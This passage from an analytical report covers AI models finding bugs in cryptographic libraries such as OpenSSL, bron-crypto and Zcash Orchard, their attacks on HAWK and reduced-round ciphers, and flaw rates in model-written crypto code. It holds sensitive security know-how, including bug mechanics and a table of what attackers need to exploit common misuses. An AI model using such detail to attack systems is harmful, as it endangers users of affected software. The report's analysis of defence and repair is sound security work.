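The firm's later audit of bron-crypto, a Go library for joint computation and threshold signatures, showed a similar pattern. *AI meets Cryptography 3* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) compares ratings for four bugs. The AI rated three higher than the maintainers did and one the same. Across both audits, the ratings matched for three of 11 bugs. Chaliasos and Pham suggest that this is because a library bug's impact depends on the programs that call the code, and a model without access to those programs rates the bug by its worst possible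 impact.

One of the bron-crypto bugs shows how this happens. `IsOnCurve` should report whether a point lies on an elliptic curve, but for three curves it ended with this line:

```go
return err != nil
```

An error means the point is not on the curve, but the function treated errors as success, so it accepted invalid points and rejected valid ones. Accepting invalid points can expose a private key. The AI rated the bug high severity, and the maintainers rated it medium. The library's own protocols never use this version of the function, so the bug put only outside programs at risk. The maintainers fixed it by changing `!=` to `==` in three places.

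A more damaging bug corrupted keys during their creation. Each player splits a private share x into x′ and x″, with x = 3x′ + x″, and sends both parts encrypted. The encryption lets other players add the numbers without decrypting them. The code added x′ once and x″ three times, instead of the reverse, so it stored an encryption of x′ + 3x″. If x′ is 40 and x″ is 50, the result is 190 instead of 170. The error doesn't leak the key, but it can prevent the players from signing, so a wallet's owners may be unable to move their money. The fix swaps the two terms.

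Models have done better on severity in reviews that were not specific to cryptography. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reviewers later examined a larger set of 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be valid, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Overestimates are more common in a group chosen for its high ratings, which could explain much of the difference.

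People also disagree about severity. In April 2026, OpenSSL rated a flaw in its AES code low, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.1 out of 10, or critical. A model therefore isn't always wrong when its severity rating differs from the maintainers', though models' tendency to overrate library bugs could waste a lot of reviewers' time.

### Flaws in OpenSSL

OpenSSL, which many programs use for encrypted connections, is one of the most heavily reviewed cryptographic libraries. Its January 2026 release fixed twelve vulnerabilities, and the company AISLE reports that its AI system found all of them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the project's own list, credits AISLE's researchers with every one, sharing the credit for one flaw with an outside researcher. It rates one high, one moderate and ten low. These five give an idea of the range:

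| Affected code | Error | Possible consequence | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parsing of `AuthEnvelopedData` messages | Copies an initialization vector without checking its length | Crash, or attacker's code running | High |
| Integrity check for PKCS#12 key files | Trusts a key length given in the file | Crash, or attacker's code running | Moderate |
| `openssl dgst` command | Signs only the first 16 MB of a file with some algorithms | Undetected changes to the rest | Low |
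| `CRYPTO_ocb128_encrypt()` | Leaves the end of some messages unprocessed | Readable, unprotected text | Low |
| `SSL_CIPHER_find()` | Mishandles an unknown cipher in some connections | Crash | Low |

OpenSSL 3.6.1 fixes all twelve errors. Only the two that leave data unprotected, in `openssl dgst` and the OCB functions, are failures of the cryptography itself. The other ten are mistakes with memory, resources or data types, which could just as easily occur in an image viewer. They still matter, because an attacker can exploit the most serious one without a valid key. But finding them shows less about a model's understanding of cryptography than the total of twelve might suggest.

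The OCB bug does require some knowledge of how encryption code works. OCB is a mode that encrypts data and protects it from tampering. On processors with AES hardware, the function encrypted a message's complete 16-byte blocks but didn't move its position forward, so it then processed the start of the message again instead of the end. In a 20-byte message, the last four bytes would remain readable, and the integrity check wouldn't cover them. The bug got a low rating partly because most programs avoid it by using OpenSSL's higher-level interface, which handles the last part of a message separately.

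AISLE's system also supplied fixes for five of the twelve. The company sells this system, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing these results, but OpenSSL's credits confirm the discoveries and who wrote the fixes. AISLE quotes the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technical officer, Tomáš Mráz, praising "the high quality of the reports".

By the next release in April, other teams were finding flaws in the same code. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* reports that AISLE found five of the seven flaws fixed in that release. One was the AES flaw with the two severity ratings, which could make the function read up to 15 bytes beyond the data it was given and crash the program. OpenSSL fixed it in version 3.6.2 and credits both AISLE and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, though AISLE reported it 63 days earlier. Fort takes this as support for the view that the system built around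 a model matters more than the model, but the support is weak because one shared bug doesn't show when each team started looking or how much computation it used.

In June, OpenSSL patched 18 more vulnerabilities. The most severe was in a function that verifies signed messages in PKCS#7, a format used for secure email. A specially made message could make the program use memory it had already freed, and possibly run an attacker's code. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* credits the discovery of this flaw to a researcher at the security company Calif, working with Claude and Anthropic.

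### What Mythos Preview found

In Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues report that the model found weaknesses in some of the most popular cryptographic libraries, affecting implementations of TLS, SSH and AES-GCM. The consequences include forged certificates and decrypted communications. Few details were available at the time. The team singled out three vulnerabilities for later reports. Two were still unpatched, and the third, a critical flaw that let attackers bypass certificate authentication, had become public on the morning the account was published.

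The team ran Claude Code with Mythos in an isolated environment and essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability in the program. The model ranked files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate agents each examined a different file and could run the program to test possible vulnerabilities. A final agent then checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

Validating a model's bug reports works best for memory errors, because established tools can detect when a program touches memory it shouldn't. All 112 memory errors that the older Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real. These tools don't detect most cryptographic errors, so somebody has to establish that the program's output is wrong. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their near-perfect method of validating reports on these errors.

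The maintainers of wolfSSL, an affected library of about two million lines of code, support the general claim. They say that Mythos's findings led to eight entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities and to the release of version 5.9.1. eWeek reports that one flaw Mythos found, since patched, could have let an attacker forge certificates. wolfSSL was already spending thousands of dollars a month on testing with Opus and other models, and none of them had found these bugs. This is good evidence that Mythos added something, but the comparison was not controlled, and the prompts, tools and budgets may have differed.

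Anthropic attributes these library flaws to implementation errors and distinguishes them from Claude's later mathematical attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and a shortened version of AES.

### Bugs in zero-knowledge proofs

Some of the most serious bugs found with AI are in code for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The cryptocurrency Zcash uses these proofs in its Orchard system to check private transactions. The researcher Taylor Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a flaw in Orchard on May 29, 2026 (Bitfinex, *Could AI Be Crypto's Next Security Reckoning?*, 2026). AESOP Academy (2026) reports that a check on elliptic-curve multiplication accepted false inputs, which would have allowed unlimited counterfeit coins. Zcash's developers deployed an emergency fix on June 3. The flaw had existed since Orchard launched in May 2022,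 and because Orchard transactions are private, there is no cryptographic way to tell whether anyone had exploited it.

zkSecurity's agent found a similar failure in OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The series overview, *AI meets Cryptography* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026), explains that one check accepted a value from the prover without verifying that it belonged to the right set of numbers. A dishonest prover could therefore make false equations pass. OpenVM 1.6.0 fixes the bug.

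### Why case reports give no detection rate

These cases show that recent models can find real bugs in mature cryptographic libraries. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because the bugs weren't public when the models found them. But as with the repository scans, recall can't be measured without a complete list of the bugs.

Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes AISLE's statement that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities given 2025 CVE numbers. That is 93% of the vulnerabilities that were found and reported, which would equal AISLE's recall only if no others existed.

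In June 2026, OpenSSL fixed a flaw that could make it accept forged `AuthEnvelopedData` messages because it didn't properly check the cipher or the length of the authentication tag. The flaw was already present in the versions OpenSSL released in January, and AISLE had found the most severe January bug in the handling of the same message type. OpenSSL credits the June discovery to four researchers, including Anthropic's Gaynor, and none from AISLE. New flaws continued to appear after several AI systems had searched the code. Kovacs (2026), in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL*, reports about a dozen more in both OpenSSL and wolfSSL in September.

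Results also vary between runs. zkSecurity's *zkao* describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 found a known bug in the Linux kernel in only 8 of 100 runs. If each run has an independent probability p of finding a bug, the chance of finding it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.08, the chance of finding the bug at least once is 57% after 10 runs and 92% after 30. Yet after the bron-crypto audit, Chaliasos and Pham concluded that repeated runs with the same setup find roughly the same bugs. Both can be true if bugs differ greatly in difficulty, since nearly every run finds the easy ones, while a hard one may take dozens of runs or never be found. A team that stops when new runs add no bugs could easily mistake the easy bugs for the complete set.

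Precision is unknown too. zkSecurity, which sells zkao, wrote only that its CIRCL audit produced "many candidate findings". When a Hacker News reader asked how many there had been for the seven real bugs, someone who works on zkao replied without giving a number. The firm reported 30 findings from its bron-crypto audit but validated only four, because the maintainers had fixed the other 26 first. Those fixes suggest that many of the 26 were real.

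The number of false reports matters to maintainers. The curl project ended its bug bounty program because it received so much AI-generated spam, even as AISLE was reporting five genuine vulnerabilities to it. Published cases are also a biased sample, because a company has little reason to write about an audit that found nothing.

A fairer test would give a model an old version of a library and count how many bugs it finds that were discovered only after the model was trained. Researchers would fix the number of runs in advance and check the model's other alerts by hand. OpenSSL's records are detailed enough for this, since they list each flaw's publication date and affected versions. The test would still measure recall only against bugs that people or other AI systems have since found.

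## Whether AI's threat to cryptography lies in code or in mathematics

Until 2026, there was a good case that AI endangers cryptography only by exposing mistakes in code. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most recorded cryptographic failures come from implementation flaws.
2. Language models find implementation flaws cheaply.
3. Language models can't break algorithms that cryptographers consider sound.
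4. So AI's threat to cryptography lies in code and not in mathematics.

The claim that models can't break sound algorithms is no longer tenable. The claims about past failures and about detection requiring few resources are more defensible, but they prove less than they seem to.

### What counts of past failures leave out

Past vulnerabilities point mainly to implementation flaws. In 2014, Lazar and colleagues analyzed 269 published cryptographic vulnerabilities and attributed 223 to misuse and 46 to library bugs, according to Krüger and colleagues. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* reports that Egele and colleagues found at least one cryptographic API misuse in 10,327 of 11,748 Android apps (88%). Many bugs in cryptographic libraries aren't themselves cryptographic. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021)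 attributes 37.2% of the vulnerabilities in eight libraries to memory errors and only 27.2% to cryptographic issues.

As with any count of alerts, the 88% may include apps that had nothing to protect at that point in the code.

The counts of code failures also include some that began in mathematics, such as signatures that rely on MD5. Of the 66 reports that Xia and colleagues sent to maintainers, 22 concerned broken algorithms. All 22 count as misuse, but at least some of them exist only because someone had already broken the algorithm.

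Weak algorithms often fail before anyone deploys them, so they never appear in the statistics. NIST holds public competitions in which cryptographers attack each other's designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that one post-quantum candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

Vulnerability databases also omit any algorithm breaks that the National Security Agency (NSA) has kept secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last US codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, although the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country.

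The past ratio of code flaws to mathematical breaks partly reflects who was searching, since few people can do original cryptanalysis while thousands can spot a hardcoded key. If AI makes cryptanalysis easy, that ratio is a poor guide to the future.

### What turns a misuse into an attack

Models do find implementation flaws cheaply, as the library audits show. But an attacker needs more than a flaw. The four misuses from the start of the report require quite different things:

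| Misuse | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardcoded key | The program and some data encrypted with the key | The data in readable form |
| ECB mode | Many ciphertexts, or a way to get chosen text encrypted | Repeated patterns, and sometimes the text |
| Predictable reset token | An account on the site and another user's login name | That user's account |
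| Certificate check that accepts everything | A position on the network between the user and the server | Traffic the attacker can read and alter |

The predictable token is the easiest to exploit because the attacker can do everything remotely. A hardcoded key in a phone app is nearly as bad if the attacker can also obtain the encrypted data. The same key in a program that never leaves a company's servers is useful only to someone who has already broken in.

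Some attacks also depend on how the target responds. The padding attack on CBC takes at most 4,096 requests for a 16-byte block, but it fails if the server gives the same response, in the same time, to every bad message.

Models are narrowing the gap between finding misuse and exploiting it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company pointed it at. Villa and colleagues describe agents that build working attacks on cryptographic code, though not for ordinary misuses such as ECB. Nobody seems to have measured what share of ordinary misuses a current model can turn into a working attack. There is good evidence that models make misuse easy to detect, and it is plausible that they also make it easy to exploit.

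### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic published two mathematical attacks that Mythos Preview had developed. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that its designers had submitted to NIST as a defense against quantum computers.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security rests on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the transformation that turns one lattice into a disguised version of it. An automorphism is a transformation that maps a lattice onto itself. Every lattice has a trivial one, which flips all points through the origin. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a nontrivial automorphism could mount an attack. They left open whether this was feasible for HAWK's lattice, and Mythos later found such an automorphism.

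The new attack roughly halves the effective key size. Recovering a key that used to take about 2^k steps now takes closer to 2^(k/2), so the designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but doubling the keys would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

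HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of model usage. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

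### The attack on reduced AES

AES-128 encrypts a block by applying the same round function ten times. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos improved the best known attack on the seven-round version.

The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by storing intermediate results in a huge table. At one stage, the previous best attack had to try all 256 values of an unknown byte and look each one up. Mythos devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to guess the byte. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with further optimizations the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

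A speedup of 800 removes less than ten bits of security, because 2^10 is 1,024. The attack also assumes that the victim encrypts 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing. At a billion blocks per second, that would take about 1.3 quadrillion years. The attack does not threaten anybody's data, even if they use the seven-round version.

It matters more that the model had so little help. In the first runs, Claude gave up, and it wrote in one message that AES-128 with five or six rounds was "just genuinely hard". The researcher told it to look for new ideas, and over the following three days sent only three substantive prompts, all variations on that request. A test that stopped after the first runs would have supported the claim that models can't do cryptanalysis.

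Mythos took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers keys, but nobody can run this attack because it needs 2^105 blocks. A computer-checked proof would help, although experts would still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

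Anthropic also described attacks on two other shortened ciphers. LEA, an international standard for low-power devices, has 24 rounds in the version studied. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Mythos also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent-128. Improvements to attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 were all less than tenfold.

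After July, someone could still have defended the original argument by restricting it to deployed algorithms at full strength, because HAWK was only a candidate and the other attacks did not break the full ciphers.

### Factoring RSA-896

The factoring of RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in September 2026 is a different kind of result. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) credits Stephen Weis of Anthropic, working with Claude. The work involved adapting existing open-source factoring software to run on graphics processors.

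That is a feat of engineering, since it made a known attack cheaper without finding a new weakness in RSA. Modern RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits and are far out of reach of this method. The risk is to old systems that still use 1,024-bit keys, which Weis thinks many organizations with large collections of graphics processors could break. Static analyzers already report such keys as a misuse. The result therefore fits the original argument quite well, because AI makes an existing mistake in a program easier to exploit.

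### The weaknesses announced in December

The defense based on deployed algorithms failed in December. On December 2, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so fixing a program's code won't remove them.

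The companies stand to gain from publicity about what their unreleased models can do, so outside confirmation matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. The NSA had briefed the centre, so this may not be a fully independent check. But both companies are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, an expense that publicity alone seems unlikely to justify.

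The public doesn't know which algorithms have the weaknesses, how much an attack would cost or how the models found them. The companies have ruled out any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and any connection to papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30. Soghoian writes that outside cryptographers found those papers interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

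Much of the speculation concerns elliptic curves, which websites use to agree on keys and prove their identity. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The guidance lists these curves among the algorithms that operators should find, but still allows the larger curve P-384 and RSA for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replies that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would probably have named them even without a new attack.

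Hurst's objection removes much of the support for the inference but doesn't show that it's false. The other evidence is thin. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that the elliptic curve P-256 was broken. Soghoian also reports that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which had a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. But the former NSA official Rob Joyce thinks people are reading too much into the announcements.

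Even a confirmed break of P-256 could mean very different things. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when someone finds an attack that is substantially cheaper than it should allow, even if nobody could afford to run it. The best general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. Suppose an attacker had a machine that could do 10^18 of these steps per second:

| Steps required | Time on this machine |
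| --- | --- |
| 2^128 | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About two weeks |

Cryptographers would call both of the faster attacks breaks, but only the one that takes 2^80 steps would let the attacker read anyone's messages. The official assurance that there is no immediate threat suggests that the number of steps is closer to that in the middle row, or that there is some other obstacle. It doesn't show how long the assurance will remain true.

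*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on December 3 that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that the weaknesses were mathematical. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack still, but it is no longer reasonable to say that AI only finds flaws in code.

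Here is how each result affects systems in use:

| Target | Result | Effect on deployed systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK | Effective key size roughly halved | None, because nobody had deployed it |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Attack 200 to 800 times faster | None |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Key recovery in under an hour | None |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Practical key recovery | None |
| RSA-896 | Number factored by a known method | Raises the risk for old 1,024-bit keys |
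| Undisclosed algorithms | Mathematical weaknesses | Some cryptography in use, at an unknown cost of attack |

### Frequency, reach and repair

Implementation flaws are far more frequent than mathematical breaks. But a misuse usually affects one program, and a library bug affects the programs that depend on the faulty function. A mathematical break affects every program that uses the algorithm, even those with correct code.

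Frequency alone doesn't determine which risk is greater. Suppose attackers exploit 10,000 misuses and each exposes 1,000 people, for a total of ten million. A mathematical break that would expose a billion people and has a 1% chance of becoming practical carries the same expected harm. The comparison depends on that 1%, which only a small group has the information to estimate.

The two risks also differ in how they can be repaired. A developer can fix a program's empty certificate check without anyone's permission. Replacing an algorithm takes coordination, because both ends of a connection have to support the new one and someone has to issue new keys and certificates. Hurst notes that operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment running for decades. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that the measure of readiness is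 whether an organization can swap algorithms, since researchers expect attacks to improve.

This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Each misuse is simple to patch, but nobody can patch them all at once, and they don't get everyone's attention as a mathematical break would. Olaiya and Nadkarni found 7,417 empty certificate checks in their Android apps, and many of those need separate fixes by developers who may have moved on. Compatibility can also prevent a fix, as it did for 11 of Xia and colleagues' findings that maintainers accepted.

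Neither kind of repair protects data that an attacker has already copied. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an NSA press release warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. A weakness can therefore be urgent without being an immediate threat. If medical records have to stay secret for 30 years, an attack that becomes practical in ten is already a problem for records sent today. Forged signatures are different, because a forger has to act while people still trust the old algorithm.

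Migration has its own risks. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new, and Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems. A mathematical break can also lead to many implementation flaws, because migration requires developers to write a lot of new cryptographic code under time pressure and with unfamiliar libraries, which makes misuse more likely.

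### Misuse in code that models write

Language models will write some of that new code, and they make many of the mistakes they can detect. Recent studies in three languages report high rates:

| Study | Language | Models | Programs with a detected flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* | Java | GPT-5.5 and Llama-3.3-70B | 36.6% and 58.5% of valid programs |
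| *CIPHER* | Python | Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.0% to 89.1% |
| *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* | Rust | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder | 57% of programs that compiled |

The Rust flaws are mostly less serious than the figure suggests. Of 240 programs, 56 compiled, and 32 of those contained a flaw. All 32 used `unwrap()` on a cryptographic operation, which makes the program stop if the operation fails. An attacker could use this flaw to crash the program with a malformed message, but not to read its data. Two programs, or 3.6% of those that compiled, had critical flaws. One used a fixed key, and the other encrypted two messages with the same nonce, a value that must never repeat under one key. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 1% to 12%.

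*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 150 Python tasks, each written in three versions. The insecure version encouraged a mistake, for example by asking the model to turn off certificate checks for compatibility. The neutral version asked for production-ready code, and the secure version demanded good practice. Across all seven models, 76.9% of programs written from the insecure prompts had at least one flaw, compared with 74.2% for the neutral prompts and 71.7% for the secure ones.

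Asking models for secure code barely helped. Manolov and colleagues suggest that models fix the mistake the prompt mentions and leave others in place. A model told to avoid a fixed initialization vector may generate a random one but still not protect the message against tampering.

The absolute rates in *CIPHER* are less reliable. GPT-4o judged the programs, choosing from 58 types of flaw, some of them minor or debatable, such as keeping a password in memory too long. A human audit of 210 verdicts found it about 86% accurate. The small Qwen2.5 Coder 7B had the lowest rate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest. Stronger models may write longer programs, which give a judge more to flag, but the study doesn't test this.

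The Java study found a larger benefit from instructions, at least for the newer model. Telling GPT-5.5 to write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms lowered its misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points, to about 18%. The same instruction lowered Llama's rate by only 5.2 points. Giving GPT-5.5 relevant documentation and examples lowered its rate to as little as 5.6%.

When the prompt listed known misuse patterns, GPT-5.5 produced 1,016 valid programs with no detected misuse. The patterns came from the same categories that *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* used for scoring, so the result provides little evidence about mistakes outside the list. Written rules similarly improved GPT-4's and GPT-4o-mini's results when they reviewed code for misuse. Models often have the necessary knowledge but apply it only when the prompt calls for it.

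None of these studies let the models test and revise their work, as coding agents do, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off. The rates are therefore probably too high for a current agent that checks its own code. We also can't tell from them whether models do worse than people, because no human programmers did the same tasks. The figure of 88% for Android apps with a misuse isn't a fair comparison, since a whole app can contain many more cryptographic calls than a short program.

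Models could increase the total number of misuses by writing much more code, even if they make mistakes less often than people do. Similar prompts may also lead to the same mistake in many unrelated programs, which would let an attacker reuse one method against all of them.

### The argument in revised form

The best remaining version of the argument is that if someone breaks the cryptography in a particular program in the next year or two, the cause will probably be a mistake in code. Such mistakes are common, attackers already know how to exploit many of them, and models make them easier to find. No mathematical attack AI companies have published so far would let anyone read the traffic of a deployed system that follows current standards. The undisclosed weaknesses are more serious, but defenders learned of them early and have replacement algorithms ready.

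This is a sensible guide for a developer with a limited budget. Someone whose app has a hardcoded key should remove it before worrying about elliptic curves, because an attacker can use the key today.

The revised argument doesn't work as a guide for everyone. Governments, banks and the maintainers of widely used protocols have to plan for rare events that would affect everything at once. Anyone whose data must stay secret for decades has to consider attacks that don't exist yet. The argument also depends on the assurance that the December weaknesses pose no immediate threat, which only people with access to the findings can check. A practical attack on P-256 would immediately invalidate the argument.

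It also no longer makes sense to treat the two risks as alternatives, because the same tools help with both. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance is for operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. To do so, an organization must know where its programs call those methods. CryptoGuard already starts by locating cryptographic calls and tracing their arguments. An analyzer with a new rule for P-256 could list most of the calls the organization needs to find, and a language model could help with those that get the algorithm's name in an unusual way.

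Defenders have some advantages when both sides use the same detectors. They have the source code and know what it protects, and they can scan a program before releasing it. In mathematics, they can attack a design while it is still a candidate, as happened with HAWK. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but other laboratories may make the same discoveries.

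A defender benefits from a finding only after fixing the problem, while an attacker can use it immediately. If nobody maintains the software, a better detector therefore helps only attackers. Even when software is maintained, fixes can lag. When Xia and colleagues published their study, maintainers had fixed only six of the 46 reported misuses they had accepted.
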